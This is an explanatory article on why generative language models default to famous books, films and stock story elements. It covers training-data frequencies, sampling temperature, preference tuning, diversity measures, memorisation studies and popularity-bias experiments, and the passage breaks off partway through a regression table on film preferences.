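# Why generative models default to famous sources and styles, and what preference tuning adds

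## How a generative model comes to have defaults

A generative model is a program that produces new text, images or code in response to a request, called a prompt. Many prompts, such as a request for a good book or a story, have thousands of acceptable answers, but models tend to return the same few. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), a paper on training models for variety, shows six answers from Qwen3-8B, a small open model made by the Chinese company Alibaba, to the prompt "Name one well received book that often appears in top book lists". All six name Harper Lee's *To Kill a Mockingbird*, and four give nearly the same praise for its themes of racial injustice and empathy.

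Six printed samples are weak evidence, and that prompt explicitly asks for an honoured book. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) ran a far larger test using prompts with no hint of prestige. They gave four models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI five wordings of "write a story", running each wording 1,000 times per model. Of the resulting 20,000 stories, 51.2% contained a lighthouse and 26.5% had a character named Elias.

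*To Kill a Mockingbird* is a prestige source, a work that critics, institutions or canonical lists honour. Elias has no such standing and is merely repeated, but an account of why models have defaults has to cover him too. "Default taste" here means what a model produces when the prompt leaves the choice open. The term describes behaviour and implies nothing about inner experience. A narrow default also doesn't prove that the model can produce nothing else. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) give the example of an assistant that suggests a recipe with animal products until it learns that the user is vegan. They measure the default and the ability to depart from it on instruction as separate properties.

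### From frequencies to a single answer

Given any stretch of text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The software draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens at each step. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over answers, written π(y | x), which is the probability of answer y given prompt x. Image generators work differently inside, but they also define a probability distribution, in their case over pictures.

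Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, sets these probabilities. Developers adjust the model over an enormous body of text so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports that this text came to 6 trillion tokens for Olmo 3, the Allen Institute's open model family. For each token, training penalises the model by −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. Suppose that in some context the data continue with option i in a share qᵢ of cases, and the model gives that option probability pᵢ. The average penalty is −Σ qᵢ log pᵢ, which is smallest when pᵢ = qᵢ for every option. An ideally pretrained model therefore matches the frequencies of its data. If 30% of the passages that name a greatest film name film A, the model gives film A a probability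 of 30% in that context. Real models only approximate this, since they also generalise from one context to another.

Sampling comes next, and it can distort these proportions a good deal. Most systems have a setting called temperature, T, which raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Take film A at 30% and seven other films at 10% each:

| Temperature | Film A | Each of the other seven |
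|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 56% | 6% |
| 0.2 | 97% | 0.4% |
| 0 (always the most probable option) | 100% | 0% |

Seven in ten passages name a film other than the most common one, but at temperature 0 the model never names one of those. The size of the lead doesn't affect the bottom row. A film with 13% would also be chosen every time if each of its rivals had a little over 12%.

The table simplifies by treating each title as a single token. At temperature 0, the software picks the most probable token at each step. If five of the seven rivals begin with "The", that word has a probability of 50%, and film A loses at the first token even though it is the most frequent answer. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (Jee and Shaw, 2026) used temperature 0 when asking eight models to choose between pairs of films, so each answer shows which film the model leans towards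 but not how strongly.

But low temperature cannot be the whole explanation. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sampled fifty answers per model to each of a hundred open-ended prompts at temperature 1, excluding only the least probable tokens, and the answers were still very similar. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) found that changing the temperature did not meaningfully reduce the sameness of model-written stories. If the same answer keeps appearing at temperature 1, the distribution itself must already be narrow.

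### What post-training adds

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues documents and is unreliable as an assistant. Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to turn the base model into an assistant. Nearly all public chatbots are post-trained models.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is usually the first step after pretraining, and it trains the model to imitate example answers. The penalty is still −log p, as in pretraining, but the dataset is much smaller and often more uniform. Dierking and colleagues point out that when each prompt has exactly one example answer, a perfect fit gives that answer a probability of one. The source of the examples also matters. One version of Olmo 3 learned from about 2.3 million worked answers, all written by two other models. Its output then became less varied, which Karouzos and colleagues interpret as ordinary frequency matching on a narrow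 set of examples.

Preference tuning trains a model on judgements instead of examples. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to give answers scores that predict these judgements, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. A KL penalty (named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another) lowers the score as the language model moves away from its starting distribution. Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same objective but fits the language model to the pairs of answers without a separate reward model.

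Matching frequencies preserves a minority answer at its minority share, but maximising a score does not. If one book recommendation scores 7.1 and another 7.0, a model that alternates between them averages 7.05, while a model that always gives the first averages 7.1. The objective therefore favours the model with no variety, even though no reader would notice the difference. The KL penalty counteracts this, but the best compromise still multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. As Dierking and colleagues note, this can turn a slight majority among annotators into a strong preference in the model.

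Mode collapse occurs when a model's outputs concentrate on a few answers even though many would do. (The mode of a distribution is its most probable value.) When a question has only one right answer, such as the date of Albert Einstein's birthday, a model should concentrate on it. Mode collapse is also different from "model collapse", the decay that occurs when developers train models on machine-made text and the rarer kinds of output gradually disappear.

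### Four candidate causes

The machinery described so far leaves room for at least four causes of a given default.

Pretraining exposure is how often a name or work occurs in the text the model first learned from. A model that matches these frequencies will often produce names that are mentioned often, whether those mentions are praise or mockery. Popularity bias is the tendency to pick well-known items more often than their fit to the request warrants.

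The acclaim expressed in the training text may also shape a model's defaults, separately from how often a work is discussed. Phrases such as "one of the greatest films ever made" appear with some titles far more often than with others, and a request for a great film resembles the passages that contain them. A film that critics revere but few people discuss could therefore be suggested ahead of a blockbuster. Jee and Shaw also distinguish the volume of discourse about a film, which they call public visibility, from the judgement it expresses. Famous works tend to have both attention and acclaim. *To Kill a Mockingbird* has plenty of each, so it is a poor test of which one matters, and works with much of one and little of the other are more informative.

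Raters' preferences begin to shape a model's defaults only during preference tuning. When two answers are equally good, raters may favour the more familiar one, a tendency called typicality bias. They may also reward surface polish. A default that comes from these preferences need not reflect the pretraining text at all.

The training objective also amplifies small leads into large ones, regardless of whether the lead came from exposure, acclaim, raters or an accident of the fine-tuning data, but it doesn't determine which answer leads. Elias is hard to explain without this kind of amplification, because Hamilton and Mimno found that the stock words of these stories are rare in both published fiction and pretraining data.

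These causes can all operate at once, and they are hard to separate because raters have read the same canonical lists that the training text contains. But the effects of exposure and acclaim in the pretraining text should already show in the base model, while the effects of raters and the preference-tuning objective can appear only in post-trained models. Comparing a base model with its post-trained versions is therefore one of the better ways to tell these causes apart, where developers have released both.

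### How researchers measure sameness

Counting identical answers would miss most of the effect, because the six recommendations of *To Kill a Mockingbird* are all worded differently. Researchers want to measure semantic diversity, which is how much several outputs to one prompt differ in meaning. They usually do this with text embeddings. A separate model turns each text into a list of several hundred numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine of the angle between two lists measures their similarity, and it is close to 1 for texts with nearly identical meanings and around 0 for unrelated texts. Subtracting the cosine from 1 gives a distance, and the average distance over all pairs of answers is the mean pairwise distance.

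That average is easy to compute and awkward to read. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed an alternative on the model of ecology, where biologists express the diversity of a habitat as an effective number of species. For n answers, one writes all the pairwise similarities into an n × n table, divides by n and computes the table's eigenvalues λᵢ, which are never negative and sum to one. The Vendi score is exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ), the exponential of their entropy. It runs from 1, when all the answers are identical, to n, when they have nothing in common. When the answers fall into clean groups, identical within a group and wholly unlike across groups, the eigenvalues that are not zero are simply the groups' shares. For ten answers:

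| Ten answers | Mean pairwise distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| Nine alike, one different | 0.20 | 1.4 |
| Two groups of five | 0.56 | 2 |
| Five groups of two | 0.89 | 5 |
| All different | 1.00 | 10 |

Between the last two rows, the number of distinct answers doubles but the mean distance barely changes. This insensitivity is one of Friedman and Dieng's main objections to averages.

Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 such measures on collections of 10,000 items in which they controlled the number of categories (variety), how evenly the items were spread across them (balance) and how different the categories were (disparity). Mean pairwise distance, the most widely used measure, performed worse than several alternatives on all three. After the retraining that *Forty Shades of Blue* describes, Qwen3-8B answered the book prompt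 with six different titles, a clear gain in variety, but four of them were similar (*The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*).

It is harder to decide what score counts as "the same". Jiang and colleagues found that the average similarity among one model's answers to one prompt exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases, whereas answers to unrelated prompts scored between 0.1 and 0.2, a range they give only as a guide to the scale. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) looked for a fairer comparison in pairs of answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. A shared topic, length and chatty register is enough to give two texts a high similarity score. The Vendi score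 has the same problem when it uses the same embeddings, because ten answers with different ideas would score about 3.2 instead of 10 if every pair had a similarity of 0.70. Some of the effect remains under the stricter comparison, since 61.2% of the pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* exceeded 0.8 even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. Embedding scores are safest for comparing models on the same prompts. For example, Karouzos and colleagues report that the Vendi score of sixteen answers fell from about 3.4 in the Olmo 3 base model to about 1.8 after post-training.

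Labelling the content directly avoids the need for embeddings. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from fifteen models and had another model record what each compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them. The effective number of comparisons, from the same entropy formula applied to the labels, was 6.2, but 132 of the answers had offered several metaphors. Among the 617 that committed to one, the effective number fell to 1.9 and the river's share rose to 85.1%. The labels point to one favourite and a long tail of rare alternatives, whereas Jiang and colleagues had described two clusters, the river and a weaver, from a two-dimensional plot of their own data. Because an effective number near two could also result from two rival favourites, any diversity score should be reported with the share of the top answer.

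Nobody knows whether people would do better with time metaphors. People have favoured the river since Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to collect human answers but set it aside because they suspected that a language model had written most of the submissions. For stories, Thennal D K and Hatzel compared ten models with human writers from the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, using both human and automatic judgements of how similar two narratives were. The models' stories were consistently more alike than the human ones.

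## Famous names in an open training corpus

A name's pretraining exposure is the number of times it occurs in a model's training text. Outsiders can rarely count this because most developers keep that text private, but the Allen Institute publishes the text behind its Olmo 3 models. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, indexed all 7.4 trillion tokens of it to look up how often any name occurs. From Wikidata, a free database of people, places and things, they sampled 5,000 entities of each of five types: people, locations, organisations, works of art and products. They used GPT-4.1 to remove ambiguous aliases (Wikidata lists "us" as an alias of the United States), then counted each entity's name and remaining aliases. They kept the 200 most frequent and the 200 least frequent entities of each type, 2,000 in all.

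The researchers compared these counts with each entity's Wikipedia page views between July 2015 and December 2024, and with popularity judgements from post-trained versions of two Olmo models. One model has 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and the other has 32 billion. In one test, the models scored each entity's popularity from 0 to 1,000. In the other, they picked the more popular of two entities. The researchers ranked the entities from these picks using the Bradley–Terry model, which fits a strength s to each entity so that the probability of picking entity i over entity j is sᵢ/(sᵢ + sⱼ).

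The table shows how well each ranking agrees with exposure, measured by Spearman correlation and averaged over the five types. A correlation of 1 means that two rankings are identical, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

| Ranking | All entities | 200 rarest | 200 most frequent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia pageviews | 0.755 | 0.101 | 0.408 |
| 7B model, scores | 0.614 | 0.235 | 0.302 |
| 7B model, pairs | 0.737 | 0.283 | 0.450 |
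| 32B model, scores | 0.753 | 0.243 | 0.358 |
| 32B model, pairs | 0.795 | 0.308 | 0.509 |

The choice of entities accounts for much of the high correlation in the first column. Suppose a model could tell the 200 frequent names from the 200 rare ones and put each group in random order. The two groups' average ranks would lie 100 places above and below the middle of the list. Dividing 100² by the variance of the ranks from 1 to 400, about 13,300, gives a correlation of 0.75. A model could therefore match most of the first column just by separating frequent names from rare ones. The other two columns test finer distinctions within each group, where agreement is moderate at best. They may understate the agreement somewhat, since correlations usually shrink when all the items come from a narrow range. For works of art, the larger model's pairwise ranking reached 0.389 among frequent names and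 0.307 among rare ones.

Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the models' judgements follow exposure more closely than Wikipedia popularity. But they report only correlations with exposure, and none between the judgements and pageviews. Their figures support only the narrower claim that the 32B model's pairwise ranking is closer to the training counts than the pageview ranking is. For the 7B model, this holds only within the two groups.

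Also, no one retrained the model after changing how often a name appeared, so something else could be driving both the counts and the judgements. Both models had been through post-training, so the study can't show that the effect comes from pretraining alone. The models had to judge which entity is more popular, which has a roughly factual answer. A model could rank two films correctly by popularity and still recommend the less popular one. The study is good evidence that models encode roughly how often people mention things, but weaker evidence about how they use that information when someone asks for a good film.

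### How some sources get extra weight

Mozafari and colleagues found that in all five entity types, a few entities have enormous numbers of mentions and a long tail have very few. Developers then change these proportions when they decide how much of each source to use. If a name occurs mₛ times in source s, and training goes through that source wₛ times, the name's exposure is Σ wₛmₛ, so a mention in a source that is used repeatedly can count several times.

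GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, is the classic example of training on some sources more heavily than others. According to OpenAI's paper, training made 3.4 passes through Wikipedia, 2.9 through a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and 1.9 through one of two book collections. It covered less than half of the much larger general web crawl, so the crawl supplied only 60% of the training text, while Wikipedia supplied 3%.

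The newer Olmo mixture samples different sources most heavily. *Olmo 3* (2025), the models' technical report, gives the make-up of Dolma 3 Mix, the text used in the main pretraining stage. The last column below is tokens used divided by tokens available.

| Source | Share of training text | Average passes |
|---|---|---|
| General web pages | 76.1% | 0.6 |
| Academic PDFs | 13.6% | 0.8 |
| Computer code | 6.9% | 3.0 |
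| Mathematical web pages | 2.6% | 4.5 |
| Scientific papers with LaTeX | 0.9% | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.04% | 0.7 |

Code and mathematics get the extra passes, and there is no separate collection of books. The developers chose these weights by training many small models on different mixtures and predicting which mixture would do best on a set of benchmarks, with an emphasis on science, mathematics and code. Wikipedia's share is about 75 times smaller than in GPT-3, but the next training stage includes 3 billion tokens of reading-comprehension exercises that another model wrote from Wikipedia passages. These exercises make up 3% of that stage's text.

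General web pages vary widely around their average. The Olmo team sorted these pages into 24 topics, gave each page a quality score, dropped the worst-scoring pages and repeated the best. In the report's example, the bottom 40% of pages are removed and the top 5% appear seven times. A novelist named mainly on high-scoring pages could therefore get several times the exposure of one named as often on middling pages. Whether acclaimed writers benefit from this is an open question.

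Copying is another source of repetition. The Olmo team cut its web collection from 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion by deleting exact and near-exact copies, then long repeated passages. But the last step only targeted repeated strings of at least 500 bytes, roughly 80 words of English. Titles, names and well-known lines are shorter, so they survive wherever different pages quote them. A book therefore keeps most of the exposure it gets from people discussing it, even after deduplication removes the exposure it gets from pirated copies.

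### What a quality filter favours

Scoring text for quality could favor critically esteemed writing in the training data. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* by rebuilding OpenAI's GPT-3 filter from its published description. The filter is a simple classifier based on words and short phrases. It is trained to distinguish three reference collections (Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit) from a random sample of the web, and a page scores well if it resembles the reference text.

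The reference text comes mostly from a narrow set of sources. In an open copy of the Reddit collection, 1% of the web domains supplied 75% of the documents, with the BBC, *The Guardian* and *The Washington Post* at the top. To see whose writing resembles the reference text, Gururangan and colleagues scored 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. Articles from schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas scored higher. The individual effects were small. A doubling of local home values was associated with a score one percentage point higher, and all the school and neighbourhood factors together explained about 14% of the variation in scores.

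Subject matter had much larger effects. Compared with opinion pieces about food, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher, those about sports 25, music 11 and film 6. Writing in the first or second person lowered the score by 5 points.

The filter measures resemblance to edited, impersonal prose on certain subjects, and its scores did not track literary acclaim. Scores for books that won a Pulitzer Prize varied widely by genre, with prizewinning poetry and plays scoring below nonfiction, novels and even fan fiction. The filter also failed to separate reliable news outlets from unreliable ones, and its scores barely correlated with examiners' marks on English-proficiency essays (0.12).

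Such a filter is therefore unlikely to favour the text of honoured books because they are honoured. It could still favour text *about* them, since newspaper reviews are the sort of page that scores well, but Gururangan and colleagues did not test that. Their results also don't carry over directly to newer filters. The Olmo team trained its classifier on examples of good text taken mostly from chatbot conversations and instruction data, plus answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms, so it rates a page highly when it reads like a helpful reply.

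### Which books models know best

Even when the training text is secret, researchers can test what a model has retained from particular books. In *Speak, Memory*, Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023) took 100 short passages from each of 571 works of fiction, hid the one name in each passage and asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 to fill it in. One of the researchers tried the task from the passages alone and got none right. GPT-4 got the name right in 98% of the passages from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, 76% from the first Harry Potter book and 57% from Orwell's *1984*.

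Most books scored far lower. GPT-4 averaged 24.4% on novels published before 1923 and 23.5% on science fiction and fantasy, but only 3.3% on bestsellers, 2.6% on Pulitzer Prize nominees and 1.7% on novels by Black authors, a group that includes award winners. Pulitzer nominees therefore scored no higher than bestsellers. The pre-1923 novels include many acclaimed classics, but anyone may post them in full because they are out of copyright, so their scores are weak evidence that acclaim matters.

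Exposure is a better explanation. Chang and colleagues searched the web for ten-word strings from each book and compared the number of hits with GPT-4's accuracy. The correlations ranged from 0.70 to 0.84 for books published before 1928 and from 0.21 to 0.41 for later books, depending on the search engine or text collection. Many of the hits for copyrighted books came from reader reviews on Goodreads and from study sites such as Course Hero, Quizlet and LitCharts. This suggests that prestige leads to exposure partly because, when teachers assign a novel, students and publishers post summaries, flashcards and quotations from it online.

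When either model got a passage wrong, the name it gave was more likely to come from a book it had memorised than from one it had not. Heavily repeated books thus affect answers about other books, which is a small-scale version of defaulting to a narrow set of sources.

*Remember to Forget* (Zhang, Seminck and Amsili, 2024) repeated the test on open models and found weaknesses in it. The software that screened the passages had missed some giveaway names, such as Hogwarts and Voldemort, and was not designed to exclude words like "Muggles". A model could recognise the book from these and guess its main character, which would be correct 29% of the time. On passages from J. R. R. Tolkien's *The Silmarillion*, ChatGPT answered "Aragorn" four times, although that was never the right name. High scores can therefore reflect familiarity with a fictional world rather than memory of the passage.

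High scores also do not show that a developer trained on the whole book. Zhang and colleagues tested saved copies of an earlier Olmo model from fourteen points in its training. The model got some names from *The Silmarillion* right early in training and improved only gradually, as expected if quotations were scattered through the training text. Its accuracy on *Pride and Prejudice* jumped near the end, perhaps because the literary collections came last, though the researchers could not match the saved copies to particular parts of the data.

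These objections matter less for a study of defaults than for copyright lawsuits. Familiarity with characters and quotations is also a form of exposure, and probably the most relevant form when someone asks for a recommendation.

Tests of exact wording show how large the inequality is. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) gave fourteen models 50 tokens from a book and computed the probability that each model would continue with exactly the next 50. They repeated this at every tenth character, for 200 books. With Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, passages with a probability of at least 1% covered 91% of the first Harry Potter book but 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey. Meta had trained the model on Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that included both novels, so the most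 likely reason for the gap is extra copies and quotations elsewhere. Microsoft did not train Phi-4 on whole copyrighted books, but the model could still complete famous passages quoted in one of them, including lines from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama.

Commercial systems show the same inequality. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) obtained long stretches of the first Harry Potter book from some of these systems, but most of their experiments recovered 10% of a book or less.

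A model can recite famous books without writing like them. *Perplexing Canon* (Wu, Moreira and colleagues, 2024) measured how predictable 9,089 American-published novels were to three small language models of a 2019 design. It classed 745 of the novels as canonical, based on prizes, syllabuses, anthologies or a classics series, and these were on average harder to predict than the rest. Canonical prose tends to have a more varied vocabulary and a denser, noun-heavy style. A model that keeps choosing probable words should therefore move away from such prose, even while it names the same authors as the greatest.

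### Famous wrong answers

It is hard to tell when a model recommends a book merely because it is well known, since a request for a good book has no wrong answer. Factual questions make this easier. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, built multiple-choice questions that let them vary how famous the wrong answers were. In one example, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a small Chinese model, picks the better-known Marguerite of Valois over the right answer, Marie de' Medici.

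Abdallah and colleagues started from four existing question sets. They had GPT-4o propose twenty wrong answers to each question and used Wikipedia pageviews to score how famous each one was. They then assembled several versions of the same question, each with one right answer and three wrong ones in random order. The table shows the percentage of right answers on 874 questions that require combining several facts. They did not report results on the third version for the two commercial models.

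| Model | Wrong answers at random | All more famous than the right one | One very famous, two moderately | All less famous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 44.9 | 45.5 | 40.3 | 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.0 | 42.0 | 34.8 | 41.8 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 31.2 | 31.1 | 27.3 | 30.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.3 | 33.6 | 26.1 | 31.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 65.1 | 58.7 | – | 67.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8 | 55.4 | – | 64.6 |

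If fame alone determined the models' choices, accuracy should be lowest in the second column and highest in the last. The two commercial models, both from 2025, follow this pattern, with gaps of about 9 points between the two columns. OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons at length before answering, fell from 70.1% with random wrong answers to 64.5% with famous ones. The four small open models don't follow the pattern. Three did slightly better with three famous wrong answers than with random ones, and the fourth scored the same on both. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that a world-famous name with no connection to the question is easy to rule out. The open models did worst in the third column, where the wrong answers were of middling fame and may have fitted the questions better.

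The study's design produces much of its more dramatic headline figures. Abdallah and colleagues report a correlation of −0.89 between answering correctly and choosing a famous option. When every wrong answer is more famous than the right one, any mistake is a famous choice, so a model that guessed at random would also show a strong negative correlation. The same applies to their finding that 99.8% of errors on questions the models could answer unaided went to a more famous name. They also report that DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose from the more famous half of the options 66% of the time. For each of the five open models with published figures, this share is 94% to 96% of the error rate, so it adds little to the accuracy scores.

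The comparison by model family has the same problem. The correlation is between −0.76 and −0.95 in every family. It is between −0.82 and −0.89 for Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and −0.87 for three generations of Llama. It is also −0.87 for Mistral-7B and for Zephyr-7B, a preference-tuned version of Mistral-7B. The paper concludes that neither scale nor preference tuning removes the bias. But the study's design pushes the correlation towards the same value for every model, so these results can hardly establish either claim.

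Another version of the test gives a cleaner estimate. All three names are wrong, one very famous and two obscure, and the right answer is "None of the above". Across the models, 34% of the choices went to the famous name, 11% to the right answer, and 55% to the two obscure names, or about 27% each. The models favoured the famous name, but not overwhelmingly.

Abdallah and colleagues also propose a remedy, PopDebias, which adjusts for fame after the model assigns probabilities to the options. It multiplies each option's probability by 1 − b × (its fame ÷ the fame of the most famous option), then rescales the results. Suppose the most famous option has a probability of 40%, and another option with a fifth of its fame has 35%. With b = 0.5, the first falls to 20% and the second to 31.5% before rescaling, so the second now ranks higher. A small regression model estimates b for each question from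 the spread of fame among the options and the model's confidence. The researchers fit the regression on a small set of questions with known answers, by default 10% of the data. A last step moves all the probabilities closer together, which reduces overconfidence without changing which option ranks first.

When the right answer was always the least famous option, PopDebias raised accuracy by an average of 27.6 points across eight models. Warning the model about the bias or asking it to reason step by step added at most 4 points. But a program using only pageviews could score 100% on this version of the test by choosing the least viewed option. The opposite version, where the right answer is the most famous, gave a more encouraging result, because accuracy still rose by 2.2 points where a blanket penalty on fame would do badly. The method needs a fame score for every option and access to the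 model's probabilities, which most commercial systems don't provide. It also needs a fixed list of options to reweight, which an open request for a book or a film doesn't include.

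## Films: critical acclaim against box-office success

Fame and acclaim are easier to separate in film than in most arts, because many of the films critics admire most drew small audiences and many of the biggest hits got poor reviews. Jee and Shaw used this to compare how fame and acclaim affect models' choices. Models should choose the hits if they mostly reflect how often a title appears in their training text, and the critics' favourites, even the obscure ones, if they reflect how highly writers rate a film.

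The researchers measured acclaim using a list of the 1,000 greatest films from the website They Shoot Pictures, Don't They?, which pools critics' lists and ballots (17,747 in the 2026 edition). They measured commercial success using Box Office Mojo's all-time ranking of films by worldwide revenue. They took all 40 films on both lists, 80 that are only on the critics' list and 80 that are only on the revenue list. Votes and ratings from users of IMDb, an online film database, give a rough idea of each set's audience.

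| Set | Films | Median IMDb votes | Median IMDb rating (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acclaimed and successful | 40 | 1,242,591 | 8.30 |
| Acclaimed only | 80 | 26,432 | 7.81 |
| Successful only | 80 | 312,582 | 6.98 |

The typical successful-only film has about twelve times as many votes as the typical acclaimed-only film. Of the acclaimed-only films, 46 predate 1980 and only 12 are in English, whereas 61 of the successful-only films are from this century and 69 are in English. The source lists differ in age too. According to They Shoot Pictures, Don't They?, 647 of its 1,000 films date from before 1980, while a revenue ranking that ignores inflation favours recent releases. Some acclaimed-only films may therefore have sold many tickets when they were released.

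Jee and Shaw tested a smaller and a larger model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and Mistral. Each query gave two titles with their release years, in random order, and asked "Which of these two films do you prefer?" The model could answer only "A" or "B". Each model made 20,000 choices, in five runs of 4,000.

Models can answer some questions about a film from its title and year alone. *Evaluating Multimodal Narrative Understanding of Popular Hollywood Films* (2026) tested three leading models this way, and they got 39% to 41% of the questions right, compared with about 25% for guessing. They did better on subjects that people often discuss, such as symbolism, than on specific visual details. When a model chooses between two titles, it is therefore probably drawing on what people have written about the films.

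### From choices to a ranking

Jee and Shaw ranked the films with the Bradley–Terry model, as Mozafari and colleagues did with names. The model gives each film a strength, and a film's chance of winning a comparison is its share of the two films' combined strength. Software finds the strengths that best fit all the recorded results. If *Pather Panchali*, Satyajit Ray's 1955 drama, has a strength of 3 and *Cars 2* has a strength of 1, *Pather Panchali* should win 3/(3 + 1), or 75%, of their comparisons. It should also beat a film with a strength of 0.5 in 3/3.5, or 86%, of comparisons, even if the run never paired them. Such predictions are needed because 200 films form 19,900 pairs, and one run of 4,000 choices can cover only about a fifth of them.

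A figure of 75% means that a film with three times its opponent's strength wins about three-quarters of such match-ups. It does not mean that a model's answer to a single match-up varies, since at temperature 0 the models almost always gave the same answer when a question was repeated.

Forcing a model to choose could also produce arbitrary answers. Such answers would often form cycles, in which a model picks X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. Random choices would produce a cycle in 25% of trios, but the eight models produced them in 3.8% to 12.7%. Rankings from separate runs had average correlations of 0.83 to 0.93, so the choices were far from random.

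But a model can choose consistently even when its preference is weak. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) asked 24 models to choose between abstract values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and also let them answer that the two were equal or that it depends. Depending on the model, 48% to 100% of the answers were neutral. The film study did not allow neutral answers, so some of the choices it recorded may reflect very slight preferences.

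### Which films win

The table shows how often the first set named in each heading won.

| Model | Acclaimed only v. successful only | Both v. successful only | Both v. acclaimed only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (smaller) | 65.6% | 79.9% | 50.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (larger) | 77.7% | 91.4% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smaller) | 70.3% | 89.5% | 60.8% |
| GPT-5.4 (larger) | 87.8% | 90.2% | 52.7% |
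| Mistral Small 3.2 (smaller) | 77.1% | 89.7% | 58.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 (larger) | 84.1% | 89.0% | 41.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Turbo (smaller) | 66.3% | 76.6% | 46.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Plus (larger) | 79.7% | 85.2% | 41.9% |

Acclaimed-only films beat successful-only films in every model, and by a wider margin in the larger model of each family. If anything, these figures understate the effect, because after an initial round the researchers mostly paired films of similar strength, which gives more information per query but pulls win rates towards 50%.

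Jee and Shaw expected films with both kinds of success to beat those with acclaim alone, but the last column doesn't show that pattern. They describe the results below 50% as not significant, probably because they tested only whether films with both kinds of success won more than half. GPT-5.4's lead of 2.7 points passed that test, so Mistral Large 3's deficit of 8.8 points is unlikely to be due to chance. At least two of the larger models seem to favour acclaimed films that were not hits over acclaimed hits.

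Larger models know more about obscure films, which could explain the effect of size. If this were the only cause, a larger model should favor the acclaimed-only films more, but not the famous films with both kinds of success. OpenAI's and Mistral's models fit this pattern. From GPT-5.4 Nano to GPT-5.4, the acclaimed-only films gained 17.5 points against the successful-only films, while the films with both gained 0.7. But in Anthropic's and Alibaba's models, both sets gained substantially, and the researchers could not identify the reason.

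One possible explanation for the size effect is a habit of choosing whichever option comes first. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between pairs of baby names, numbers or invented cities. With baby names, Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the first option 82% of the time. Random ordering prevents this habit from favouring either set of films, but the habit still moves win rates towards 50%. If Haiku automatically took the first film in 28% of queries and otherwise chose as Sonnet does, its first two figures in the table would be 69.9% and 79.8%. That would account for about two-thirds of its gap from Sonnet in the first column and all of it in the second. The win rates alone can't confirm this explanation, but it is a reason not to read the size effect as a preference for acclaim that grows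 with model size.

The individual rankings show that acclaim helps a film only if the film has had some exposure. Across all the models, the top five films were *Spirited Away*, *The Godfather*, *Portrait of a Lady on Fire*, *Pather Panchali* and *Yojimbo*, the last three from the acclaimed-only set. Four of the bottom five were hits without acclaim, including *The Angry Birds Movie* and *Cars 2*. The fifth was *Twenty Years Later*, an acclaimed Brazilian film from 1984, which did badly in every model, perhaps because its plain translated title had few associations. Unfamiliarity may also have hurt the hits from 2024 and 2025 in the bottom five, which may have barely appeared in some models' training data.

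### Holding visibility constant

Jee and Shaw ran four regressions on the film strengths to separate acclaim from the other differences between the sets. They took the logarithm of each strength, standardized it within each model and pooled the eight models. The first regression compares the sets without adjustment. The others add, one at a time, the film's era, its IMDb votes as a proxy for public visibility and its IMDb rating as a proxy for popular reception. The table's first two columns show how far each set is above or below the films with both kinds of success, and the third shows the difference between those two columns.

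| Adjusted for | Acclaimed only | Successful only | Gap | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.219 | −1.192 | 0.97 | 27.0% |
| Era | −0.138 | −1.136 | 1.00 | 30.0% |
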